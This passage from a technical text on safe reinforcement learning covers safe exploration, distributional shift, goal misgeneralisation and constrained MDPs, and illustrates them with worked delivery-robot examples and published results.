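Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even asymptotic optimality is a dangerous aim. Their theorem covers agents whose expected return approaches the best available, with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate. It also assumes that no course of action in the real environment brings nearly the highest possible reward for ever (the "No Heaven" assumption). Under these conditions, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or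 become inaccessible. "Inaccessible" means that after some time, the agent never again has a recognisable opportunity to bring the event about with more than a negligible chance. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent is eventually either destroyed or, as Cohen and colleagues put it, incapacitated.

The proof shows that such an agent must keep repeating every course of action for as long as the opportunity keeps arising. Suppose a robot has rolled down a flight of stairs three times and never does it again. In some environment consistent with everything the robot has observed, a fourth attempt would bring the highest possible reward for ever. The robot never makes that attempt, so it never gets evidence against this environment. If this were the real environment, the robot would keep earning less than it could, so it would not be asymptotically optimal there. But if each attempt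 has at least a fixed chance ε of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. The No Heaven assumption matters because an agent already earning the maximum would lose nothing by ignoring the stairs.

Cohen and colleagues prove a slightly weaker result for agents that approach the optimum only on average over time, and they count posterior sampling among the methods that end in destruction or incapacity. Incapacity need not be a disaster for a simple machine. For example, a fence around the stairs stops a delivery robot from falling down them and leaves it just as useful. But Cohen and colleagues argue that for a more advanced agent, having no means of destroying itself would imply a huge loss of ability.

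The theorem puts no limit on when destruction occurs, so it could come long after a robot's working life ends. It also doesn't apply to agents with weaker guarantees of optimality. PPO, for example, isn't guaranteed to be optimal in every computable environment. Neither is a Bayes-optimal agent, which maximises its expected return under its own beliefs and may decide that further exploration isn't worth the risk.

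Cohen and colleagues give an example of such an agent. A safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives 0 until some unknown time and 1 from then on, and the agent starts out believing there is a 50% chance that it will always give 0. With a discount factor of 0.9, and returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, trying the uncertain action at the first step is worth 0.59, so the agent explores. If it tries again at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99% sure that the action will never give a reward. Another attempt is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent stops for good. It therefore misses the reward if the action starts giving 1 at step 200. Its caution also depends on its initial beliefs. Leike and colleagues point out that with bad enough initial beliefs, a Bayesian agent can keep to almost any poor policy that yields some reward.

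### Simulators and mentors

The most common way to avoid harm is to explore in a simulator, as Gigaflow's cars did, where accidents cause no physical damage. However, the robot can only learn about dangers that the simulator contains, and errors in the simulator carry over into the policy. A robot can also start exploring in simulation and continue on real hardware. *SLAC* (2025) trains a robot in simulation to produce a varied set of movements, penalising large or sudden actions, collisions and excessive force. The real robot then learns its task by choosing among these movements, so the penalties have already discouraged the most violent ones.

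A human mentor can do the risky exploration instead. Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, an agent that never explores by itself. It sometimes lets the mentor choose the actions, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. Its initial uncertainty is finite, so there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and it may do better.

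An approximate version of Mentee ran on a ten-by-ten grid in which each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap that deducted 30 points per step for ever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than the mentor and three agents designed for asymptotic optimality, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee gave control to the mentor on 6.7% of steps.

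The guarantee depends on the mentor not causing the accident the designer fears. It also covers only exploration, so Mentee could still enter a trap while acting on its own mistaken beliefs. Where a mentor can recognise danger in time, Cohen and colleagues would rather have the mentor veto dangerous actions. But people often avoid dangerous sequences of actions only because the sequences are complicated and unfamiliar, and they might not recognise one when a machine began it.

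### Expanding from a safe starting point

People learning to fly a model helicopter lift it slightly, put it down and go a little higher next time. Moldovan and Abbeel formalised this idea of exploring only where you can get back. They call an exploration policy safe at level δ if, whenever someone recalls the robot, it can return home with probability at least δ. The robot must use a single return policy, chosen using what it knows. If the way back is on the left in half of the possible worlds and on the right in the other half, a way back always exists, but the robot can't rely on finding it.

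Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that a planner can check efficiently, at the cost of ruling out some safe policies. They tested the method in a simulation of a rover on a two-square-kilometre area of Mars. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could enter craters that it couldn't leave. The table gives the results after 15,000 steps, with learning measured as the fall in entropy (uncertainty) about the terrain:

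| Required chance of being able to return | Fall in uncertainty | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 90% | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 70% | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No requirement | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Caution therefore helped exploration here, although the rover learned much less under the strictest setting than under the 70% one. A required chance of 100% was impossible to meet.

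SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, applies the same idea to tuning a machine's settings. It starts from settings known to be safe and models how safety varies between settings. It then tests only settings that are safe even on a pessimistic estimate, choosing those that might be the best or might enlarge the safe set. Suppose a robot is at least 6 cm from tipping over at 0.5 metres per second, and this margin shrinks by at most 20 cm for each extra metre per second. Speeds up to 0.8 metres per second are then safe. If a test at 0.8 gives a margin of at least 4 cm, the limit rises to 1.0.

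*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapts SafeOpt to tune a drone's controller without needing a known limit on how fast safety can change. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) handles several safety limits at once and proves that the safe set grows as far as it can. The robot still can't cross unsafe settings to reach better ones beyond them. The method also needs a safe setting to start from, as *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) makes clear.

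In an MDP, a state can be safe in itself but impossible to leave safely. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) therefore lets a rover add a place to the safe set only if it can get there and back safely. That method assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, and *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) extends it to random outcomes. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) states that methods that guarantee safety throughout learning are hard to scale to problems with many dimensions.

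SOOPER starts from a cautious policy instead of a list of safe states. Before each action, it adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if it took the action and then followed the cautious policy. If the total reaches the budget, it switches to the cautious policy immediately. Otherwise, it explores optimistically, giving a bonus to actions whose outcomes its world model can't yet predict well.

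Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER stays within the budget in every run and has sublinear regret compared with the best policy that does so. The proof requires a cautious policy that is safe, a model whose error margins contain the true values, and a fresh start for every run, so SOOPER doesn't remove the need for recovery.

### Accidents on real robots

Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled car, which had to reach a goal behind three tyres. In five repetitions, average costs stayed within the budget throughout training, and the final policy earned about twice the reward of the cautious one. The cost of hitting a tyre depended on the car's kinetic energy, so the car may have hit tyres without exceeding the budget.

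Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, counted the accidents. They trained a robot arm to insert a USB plug without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas around a circuit board. A learned critic checks each action before the arm carries it out. If the critic predicts a high risk, or has too little evidence to judge, a recovery policy moves the arm away. Each method had three training sessions of three hours:

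| Method | Unsafe events per session | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| SEVI | 15 ± 4 | 83% |
| SEVI without the check for uncertainty | 32 ± 5 | 66% |
| Recovery with a standard risk estimate (SQRL) | 35 ± 3 | 68% |
| Penalty for unsafe events (SAC-C) | 37 ± 6 | 70% |
| No safety mechanism (SAC) | 49 ± 4 | 61% |
| No safety mechanism (SERL) | 56 ± 7 | 71% |

Checking for uncertainty halved the number of unsafe events and raised the success rate, so safety and learning did not conflict here. But 15 events in three hours is still one every 12 minutes, a rate that may be tolerable for a plug but would not be for a car. Training the recovery policy also took 200 human demonstrations recorded close to failure. Shithil and Liu offer no guarantee against violations, and the exact size of the improvement is uncertain because each method had only three sessions.

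### Learning only from recordings

A robot can avoid live exploration during training by learning only from recorded data, as Dreamer 4 did in Minecraft. This approach, called offline reinforcement learning, can't cause an accident during training because the robot takes no actions. But if people steered the delivery robot for a year and always chose the long route, the logs would contain no information about the short one. If they took the short route 29 times, the logs would probably include a fall, but that accident would have happened while the data was being collected.

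Wei (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Trustworthy AI*, considers it unrealistic to assume that recorded data covers every relevant situation. Wei's method, WSAC, needs only partial coverage and is designed to improve safely on an existing policy, which is a much weaker goal than finding the best one. Its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of recorded samples, so halving the error takes four times as much data.

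Recordings can also provide the cautious policy from which live learning starts. In a second experiment, Wendl and colleagues trained this policy on about ten minutes of recorded driving, and SOOPER then improved it on the real car while keeping within the cost budget. A robot that relies on recordings alone cannot correct its policy this way before deployment, and on its first trip it may meet a situation that nobody recorded.

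## What happens when deployment differs from training?

A trained policy reflects its training conditions, which can change. With a fall penalty of 5 and no discounting, the delivery robot prefers the short route, worth 7.5, to the long one, worth 7. Then someone waxes the floor, raising the chance of a fall from 10% to 30% and reducing the short route's value to 4.5. A robot that has stopped learning keeps taking the short route and averages 2.5 less per run than it would on the long one.

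A smaller change would have done less harm. The short route remains the better choice until the risk of a fall reaches 13.3%, so a rise to 13% lowers the robot's return without making its policy wrong. The larger change, to 30%, takes time to detect. Someone who only counts falls needs about 20 trips on average, six of them ending in a fall, before the results are 20 times as likely under a 30% risk as under a 10% risk.

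### Which part of the problem has changed?

Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the probability of everything that happens in one step as a product:

p(s) p(o|s) p(a|s,o) p(s′|s,a) p(r|s,a,s′)

The factors describe the initial state, the observation, the execution of the policy, the transition to the next state and the reward. Any of them can change between training and deployment or while the machine is running. Waxing the floor changes the transitions, knocking the camera changes the observations, and running the same network on a cheaper chip that rounds its numbers changes the execution.

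Some changes are hard for an agent to detect. In one example, an agent starts on the left 70% of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30% of the time, but the camera is now mirrored. The agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, so it cannot detect the change from its images until it moves.

Wibowo and colleagues classified the tests in 11 published studies of robustness and adaptation. All 11 changed the initial states, the transitions or both, and one also changed the rewards. None changed the observations or the execution of the policy. Wibowo and colleagues chose the studies as illustrations, so other researchers may well have tested these two kinds of change. Whether a test changes the observations also depends on how one classifies the change. They count a new background colour as a different initial state, because the scene has changed and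 the camera has not, but another reader might call it a change in observations.

Wibowo and colleagues' reanalysis of published benchmarks shows why test results for one part are a poor guide to another. A PPO policy for a simulated running robot lost 84% of its return when testers added random noise to its observations, but 34% when they added the same amount of noise to its actions. Even two changes to the same part can have very different effects. In CARLA, a policy trained from images with a method called SVEA lost none of its return under mild changes of weather, but about 96% when it moved from motorways to roundabouts, narrow roads and tunnels. The CARLA percentages are approximate because the researchers read the training scores off published graphs. TerraZero's policies coped much better with unfamiliar maps, but they received exact positions instead of images.

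In a further experiment, learning continued after the change. DQN, PPO and A2C, a simpler actor-critic method, each spent 250 episodes learning to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid. The researchers then changed one part of the problem and let the agents learn for another 150 episodes. These are the success rates at the end:

| Part changed | Change | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (just before the change) | – | 96% | 81% | 73% |
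| Initial states | Start on the right side instead of the bottom | 48% | 81% | 62% |
| Transitions | Obstacles move | 91% | 44% | 40% |
| Observations | The agent's view shifts by one cell in each direction | 61% | 65% | 90% |
| Rewards | Costlier steps, cheaper collisions, smaller prize | 68% | 61% | 62% |
| Execution | The network's outputs are rounded | 77% | 78% | 83% |

DQN performed best with moving obstacles and worst with a new starting side. PPO was still improving when the conditions changed, so its later scores overstate how well it adapted. Each figure is an average of only five runs, which varied widely, so the small differences mean little.

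### How a small error grows with the horizon

The simulation lemma limits how far a policy's value can differ between two environments, such as a simulator and the real world. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let ε_R be the largest difference in expected reward. Let ε_T be the largest difference in transition probabilities, added up over all possible next states. For the waxed floor, ε_T is 0.4, because a fall has become 0.2 more likely and a safe arrival 0.2 less likely. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original form as

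|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²)

Here V and V̂ are the values of the same policy in the two environments. The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is roughly the number of steps that count towards the value. The effect of a reward error on the value grows in proportion to the horizon, while the effect of a transition error grows with the horizon's square.

The original bound is too pessimistic over long horizons. It treats each step as if a fresh share of the probability went astray, and these shares eventually add up to more than the whole. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two environments still agree. At each step they share at least 1 − ε_T/2 of the probability, so after t steps the overlap is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. Within the overlap the rewards differ by at most ε_R, and outside it by at most 1. Adding up the discounted differences gives

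|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R)/(1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

No smaller bound is possible, because a simple example reaches it. In one environment, a machine stays in a good state for ever and earns 1 per step. In the other, it earns 1 − ε_R per step and has a chance of ε_T/2 at each step of slipping into a state that earns nothing and has no way out. With identical rewards and a 1% chance of slipping, the bounds are:

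| Discount factor | Highest possible value | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

An error of one percentage point can therefore cost 8% of the value over a short horizon and 91% over a long one.

The policy chosen in the simulator may also perform worse in the real world than the best policy there. This loss is at most twice the bound, because the simulator may underestimate the best policy's value and overestimate the chosen policy's. The delivery robot's old model overestimates the short route's value by 3 and is still accurate for the long one, so the loss can't exceed 3, and it is actually 2.5. Real losses are often far smaller than the bound, which assumes that all errors are in the same direction and that nothing brings the machine back on course.

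### When the policy causes the shift itself

Wibowo and colleagues use "distributional shift" only for a change in one of the five parts. In the wider sense, a policy can also cause a shift by itself. For example, a policy that only copies recorded driving, a method called behaviour cloning, can stray into situations that the recordings don't cover.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, H. Suppose a policy earns 1 for every step on course and, in the expert's states, makes a mistake with probability ε at each step. The chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε, and it costs at most the remaining H − t + 1 steps. Adding up all the steps gives

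expected loss ≤ ε[H + (H − 1) + … + 1] = εH(H + 1)/2

If ε is only an average and the mistakes cluster near the start, the bound rises to εH². *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) also caps the bound at H, the most a policy can lose.

A policy that makes one mistake per thousand steps and cannot recover loses an average of about 5 steps in a 100-step task, but 368 in a 1,000-step task. If it could recover from each mistake after losing one step, it would lose an average of only 0.1 and 1 steps. DAgger takes advantage of recovery by having an expert correct the policy as it runs. If the expert could recover from any single mistake with a loss of at most μ, DAgger's loss grows with μH, where H is the number of steps in the task.

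Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that behaviour cloning can also achieve linear rather than quadratic growth, without asking the expert any questions. The expert must be deterministic, the learner must use the same network at every step, and training must minimise the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner for giving the expert's action a low probability. Under these conditions, methods like DAgger have no general advantage. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the share of reward lost did not grow with the length of the task.

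Steering angles and motor forces are harder to imitate because they vary continuously, so a learner almost never reproduces one exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the horizon, even if the machine itself is stable. The instability comes from the feedback loop between the machine and the imperfect learned policy. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of states avoid the problem, even for an unstable machine. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) also recommends such exploratory data, along with training the policy to output several actions at a time.

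### Why recorded data makes untried actions look good

Offline reinforcement learning aims to improve on the recorded behaviour, so it has to evaluate actions that may not appear in the recordings. Q-learning is badly suited to this because the maximum in its update includes actions that nobody took. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that a network can give such an action a high value by accident, and that no data will correct the error.

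Suppose the fall penalty is 50, so that the short route is worth 3, and the recordings contain only trips on the long route, worth 7. If the network wrongly estimates the short route at 8, the junction where the routes split also appears to be worth 8. After the one-point step penalty, the corridor leading to the junction appears to be worth 7 instead of 6, and the error spreads backwards through every earlier state. A robot learning live would try the short route, fall and lower its estimate, but an offline learner never gets that evidence. *SMAC* (2026) describes how the error then grows, because the policy learns to prefer the overrated action and the next updates rely on it more heavily.

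Most remedies keep the policy close to the recorded actions, leave unrecorded actions out of the update, or lower their estimated values. Lowering the values is the opposite of the optimism that helps a live learner explore, since an offline learner can't check whether a promising action is as good as it looks. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the pessimistic estimate as

Q̂(s,a) = r̂(s,a) + expected value of the next state − Γ(s,a)

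The penalty Γ is large where the recordings contain few examples of the action and small where they contain many.

Suppose the recordings contain 100 long trips and four short ones, and none of the short trips ended in a fall, which has a 66% chance of happening. The short trips earned 9 each, so a learner that relies only on averages takes the short route. If the penalty Γ is 6/√n, where n is the number of examples, the short route scores 9 − 3 = 6 and the long one 7 − 0.6 = 6.4, so the robot correctly takes the long route. With a penalty of 2/√n, the scores would be 8 and 6.8, and the robot would wrongly take the short route. But if a fall reduced the reward by only 5, the short route would be better, and the heavier penalty would make the robot wrongly take the long one.

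Conservative Q-learning adds a term to the training loss instead of counting examples. The term pushes down the values of actions sampled from a broad range and holds up those of recorded actions. Its weight is typically between 1 and 10, or is adjusted automatically during training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that too much weight makes the learner too pessimistic to be useful.

Pessimism has one large theoretical advantage. Its guarantee requires good data only on the states and actions that the optimal policy visits, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*. But pessimism does not protect against a change in the world. If the recordings contain a thousand short trips along a route from before the floor was waxed, the penalty for that route is tiny, and the robot takes it even though it has become dangerous.

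### Training for a range of conditions

A designer who expects conditions to vary can train for the variation. Domain randomisation draws a new version of the environment for each training episode, as the Tartu researchers did with the steering of their simulated cars, and maximises the average return. A robust MDP instead specifies a set 𝒫 of possible transition probabilities and maximises the worst return within it:

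max_π min_{P∈𝒫} J(π,P)

Suppose the fall penalty is 5, the floor is waxed on one day in ten, and the robot can't tell which day it is. The average risk is 12%, so the short route is worth 7.2 on average. Domain randomisation therefore favours the short route, although on waxed days the robot earns 2.5 less per run than it would on the long route. It would favour the long route only if the floor were waxed on more than one day in six. A robust robot plans for the worst case and takes the long route every day. It earns 0.5 less per run than the short route on dry days, and 0.2 less per run on average across all days.

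The result also depends on which dangers the designer includes. Suppose the designer also allows for a 20% risk of a fall at the end of the long route. The long route's worst case is then 4, compared with 4.5 for the short route, so the robust robot switches to the short route. If the long route is in fact safe and the short one is waxed, the added precaution has made the robot choose the more dangerous route.

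In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest comparison of such methods so far. They built a library of 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones and tested them under 273 disturbances. The main comparison covered 14 robust and six standard algorithms on tasks in walking, manipulation, navigation and vehicle control. They trained each algorithm in its usual way, then tested it under the disturbances without further learning. On a scale set by fixed reference returns for each task, the robust algorithms scored 10.3 points higher than the standard ones under the mildest disturbances. Under the most severe, the lead shrank to 5.1 points and both groups performed much worse.

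Most of the gain came from algorithms that train by live interaction. Those that learn from recordings usually performed much like the standard algorithm they were based on, perhaps because the recordings didn't cover the disturbances, or because pessimism left them little room to improve. An algorithm's stated purpose also didn't reliably predict its strengths. For example, one that trains against false observations came first under disturbed actions as well.

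Combined disturbances were worse than any single one. When Chen and colleagues subjected a one-legged hopping robot and a robot arm to several realistic changes at once, even the strongest algorithms fell below half their normal scores. Delays alone cut the hopping robot's score by about two-thirds, because the robot falls if it corrects its balance too late. Moving the arm's goal lowered its score by about a quarter.

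How large a change looks is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Chen and colleagues also tested a model that controls a two-armed robot from camera images and instructions. The strongest blur altered the images by 13% and cut performance to a third. Brightness changes altered the images seven times as much but did almost no harm. The model also kept 95% of its performance under the largest change in gravity.

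### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

In most of these failures, the policy becomes worse at its task (capability misgeneralisation). A policy can also remain capable in new conditions but pursue something its designer didn't want (goal misgeneralisation). *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces this distinction to work by Langosco and colleagues in 2022.

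Their best-known experiment used CoinRun, a video game in which an agent runs past obstacles to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully but ignored the coin and ran to the end. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes two similar cases. An agent trained in mazes with cheese in the upper right corner went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. Another learned to open chests with keys where keys were scarce, and kept collecting keys when it had more than it could use.

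The reward was correct in all three cases, which separates them from reward hacking. The CoinRun agent was rewarded only for reaching the coin. But "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour one goal over the other.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) formalises this by comparing a true goal with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and a level is C-distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy goal falls short of the best true return by more than C. The share of distinguishing levels is α in training and rises to β in deployment.

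Training never finds an exactly optimal policy, so suppose it accepts any policy within ε of the best average return. A policy that pursues the proxy goal loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the rest, so its average loss in training is at most α. If α is no larger than ε, training may therefore produce such a policy. In deployment, it can lose more than βC. With α = 0.01, β = 0.9 and C = 0.8, a policy that loses at most 0.01 in training can lose more than 0.72 in deployment.

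The theorem establishes only that training can produce such a policy. Which acceptable policy training finds depends on the network and the learning algorithm.

### Searching for levels that expose the wrong goal

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the policy to minimise regret, the gap between the best possible return in a level and the policy's return. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret for the policy to train on. A mouse that runs to the corner has high regret in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing those levels until the mouse goes for the cheese. Unlike the attacks on Go programs, which found rare weaknesses after training, this adversary searches for them while the policy can still learn.

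A policy that observes the whole level could in principle act optimally in each one, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most ε in every level, and so under any mixture of levels in deployment.

Maximising the worst-case return, as a robust MDP does, wouldn't give the same guarantee. If the cheese is walled off in one level, every policy scores zero in that level. All policies then have the same worst case, so the mouse has no incentive to look for cheese in other levels. Regret in the walled-off level is zero, so an adversary that maximises regret won't choose it.

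The researchers tested the idea in three grid mazes. The cheese was usually in the corner in the first maze and on a dish in the second, and in the third the mouse used keys to open chests. With domain randomisation, the mouse learned the intended goal only if about 10% of the training levels were distinguishing in the corner and chest mazes, or about 1% in the dish maze. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2% was enough in CoinRun, so no single percentage is safe for every task.

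The regret-based methods needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner maze, all of them succeeded when 1% of training levels were distinguishing. The strongest method stores high-regret levels, makes small edits to them and calculates the best possible return exactly. It remained robust in all three mazes even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

Outside a small maze, nobody can calculate the best possible return. A more practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved in the level. In the chest maze, this version of the strongest method did worse than domain randomisation. The agent seldom scored well by chance in levels with few chests, so its best result there was low and its regret looked small. The adversary therefore passed over the levels the agent most needed.

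A regret-based adversary can't select a level it can't reach. When training included no distinguishing levels, the method worked only if its edits could create some. The theory also assumes that the reward remains correct in these unusual levels, where designers are most likely to have made a mistake.

### Finding out which goal a policy has learned

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also scored their failing policies on the proxy goal, and the high scores showed that the policies were competent. That test only works if the designer has guessed the proxy goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for learned goals without guessing them first. They trained 108 agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, in 276 different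 pairings, and recorded which object it reached first.

The agents' choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a single score per agent, and from these scores they could predict the more frequent choice in 90% of the pairings left out of the calculation. Shape usually mattered more than colour, although the reward had never distinguished between the two.

Most of the agents had trained on two goals in succession, and their preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. If the goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for it, and the agents learned less about the new feature. For instance, an agent trained to reach a red cross and then a red ring would have a stronger preference for red and a weaker one for rings than an agent that hadn't started with a red goal. Retraining a misdirected policy on the right goal may therefore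 leave part of the wrong one in place, though the evidence comes only from toy mazes.

A designer can also try to read the goal from the policy itself. Marton (2026), in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, trains policies that are small decision trees, which are sequences of yes-or-no questions about what the agent observes. One policy learned to cross a grid containing lava and reach a goal that was always in the top right corner. It succeeded every time, but none of the questions in its tree were about where the goal was. The agent only kept an empty cell on its left, which meant following the wall, and avoided stepping into lava.

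Marton then moved the goal and the lava, and the agent got stuck. Marton calls this goal misgeneralisation, but it is closer to a loss of competence, because a stuck agent isn't competently pursuing any goal. The difference matters because a robot stuck against a wall is easy to notice, while one that travels smoothly to the wrong place may not be. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add that making a policy more capable without correcting its goal could make the outcome worse.

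In either case, reading the tree revealed the fault before anyone had designed a test for it. After retraining with domain randomisation, the agent solved the altered grids, and its new tree did include a check for the goal. On some tasks, however, a readable tree performs worse than an ordinary network. Marton's tree scored −323 at swinging up and balancing a pendulum, while an ordinary network scored −191. Trees copied from a trained network did much worse, scoring −854 at best, so someone reading the copy would be studying a different policy from the network's.

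## How much protection do safety constraints and run-time checks give?

A fall penalty influences how often the delivery robot falls, but the designer has to work out the resulting rate. A constrained MDP lets the designer set the maximum acceptable rate directly, and training searches for the best policy that stays within that limit. Run-time checks leave the policy as it is and block individual actions that look dangerous.

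### Limiting falls instead of pricing them

A constrained MDP adds a cost for each step, separate from the reward, and a limit d on the expected total cost. If J(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_c(π) its expected total cost, the task is to

maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Suppose the robot receives no penalty for falling, so that without discounting the short route is worth 8 and the long one 7. Each fall instead has a cost of 1, and the owner accepts falls on at most 5% of runs. If the robot takes the short route on a share q of its runs, it earns 7 + q on average and falls on 0.1q of them. The limit allows q to be at most 0.5, so the best policy chooses the short route at random half the time and earns 7.5 on average. A problem can also have several costs, each with its own limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues,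 2026) associates random policies with problems that have several limits, but in this example a single limit is enough to require one.

The standard way to solve such a problem is to charge a price λ, called a multiplier, for each unit of cost above the limit. This gives the Lagrangian:

L(π,λ) = J(π) − λ[J_c(π) − d], with λ ≥ 0

For a policy within the limit, the lowest value of L over all λ is J(π), at λ = 0. For a policy that exceeds the limit, L falls without end as λ grows. The policy with the highest such minimum therefore solves the original problem. Algorithms work in the opposite order. For each λ they look for the best policy, which is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, and then they look for the λ that gives the lowest result. For the robot,

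L = 7 + q − λ(0.1q − 0.05) = 7 + 0.05λ + q(1 − 0.1λ)

If λ is below 10, the best policy always takes the short route, which gives 8 − 0.05λ. If λ is above 10, it always takes the long route, which gives 7 + 0.05λ. The minimum over λ is 7.5, at λ = 10, which equals the value of the constrained optimum. Optimising over policies and λ in either order gives the same value for any finite constrained MDP whose constraints some policy can satisfy, because return and cost are both linear in the policy's visit counts, which makes the problem a linear program.

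The multiplier is the rate at which the return rises as the limit is relaxed, so moving the limit from 5% to 6% would raise the return by 10 × 0.01 = 0.1. It is also the fall penalty at which the two routes score the same. But a designer can't replace the limit with a penalty of 10, because every mixture of the routes then scores 7 and nothing steers training towards taking the short route on half of runs. With a penalty of 9.9 the robot always takes the short route and falls on 10% of runs, and with 10.1 it never takes that route.

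### What should the limit apply to?

The robot meets the 5% limit only on average. It takes a route with a 10% risk on half of its runs, and the safe runs offset the dangerous ones. A car could likewise meet a limit on average collisions by driving very safely in daylight and badly at night.

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven kinds of limit, some on averages, some on probabilities and some on every single step. The choice matters even for the delivery robot:

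| Limit | Runs on the short route | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| At most 0.05 falls per run on average | 50% | 7.5 |
| At most a 5% chance of any fall during a run | 50% | 7.5 |
| At most 0.05 falls per run on average in the worst 10% of runs | 5% | 7.05 |
| At most a 5% risk on whichever route the robot has picked | 0% | 7 |
| No chance of a fall at any step | 0% | 7 |

The first two limits agree only because a fall ends the run. A robot that spends 20 steps in a forbidden area on 1% of its runs averages 0.2 unsafe steps per run, but its probability of entering the area is 0.01. Without discounting, the average number of unsafe steps is never lower than the probability of at least one, so designers often limit the average as a cautious substitute for the probability, which is harder to handle. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023) derive bounds in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical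 Reinforcement Learning* showing that limiting the probability itself gives a better trade-off between reward and safety. If the cost is discounted, limiting the average is no longer a cautious substitute. At a discount factor of 0.99, a fall at step 100 counts for only 0.37, so a limit of 0.05 would permit a nearly 14% chance of such a fall.

A limit on damage in the worst runs controls tail risk, which is usually measured by the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average damage in the worst few per cent of runs. A policy that does $5 of damage on every run has the same average damage as one that does $500 of damage on 1% of runs. A 5% limit on the chance of any damage would rule out the first policy and allow the second, while a $100 limit on the average damage in the worst 1% of runs would allow the first and rule out the second.

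Limits that apply at every step are the strictest, and they may be impossible to meet. If the long route also had a tiny risk of a fall, no policy would meet them. Guarantees that such limits will hold therefore usually assume that disturbances never exceed a known size.

### Training a policy within a limit

Lagrangian methods train the policy and the multiplier together. One critic estimates future reward and another future cost, and the policy learns from the reward minus λ times the cost. After each batch of runs, the method updates the multiplier:

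λ ← max(0, λ + β[J_c − d])

The penalty λ increases while the policy exceeds the limit and decreases once it complies. Suppose the robot starts at λ = 0, updates λ after every 100 runs with β = 10, and always takes the best route for the current λ. On the short route, its fall rate exceeds the limit by 0.05, so λ rises by 0.5 per update and takes 20 updates to reach 10. By then the robot has made 2,000 runs and fallen about 200 times, twice as often as the limit allows. Once λ passes 10, the robot switches to the long route, λ drops, and the robot switches back.

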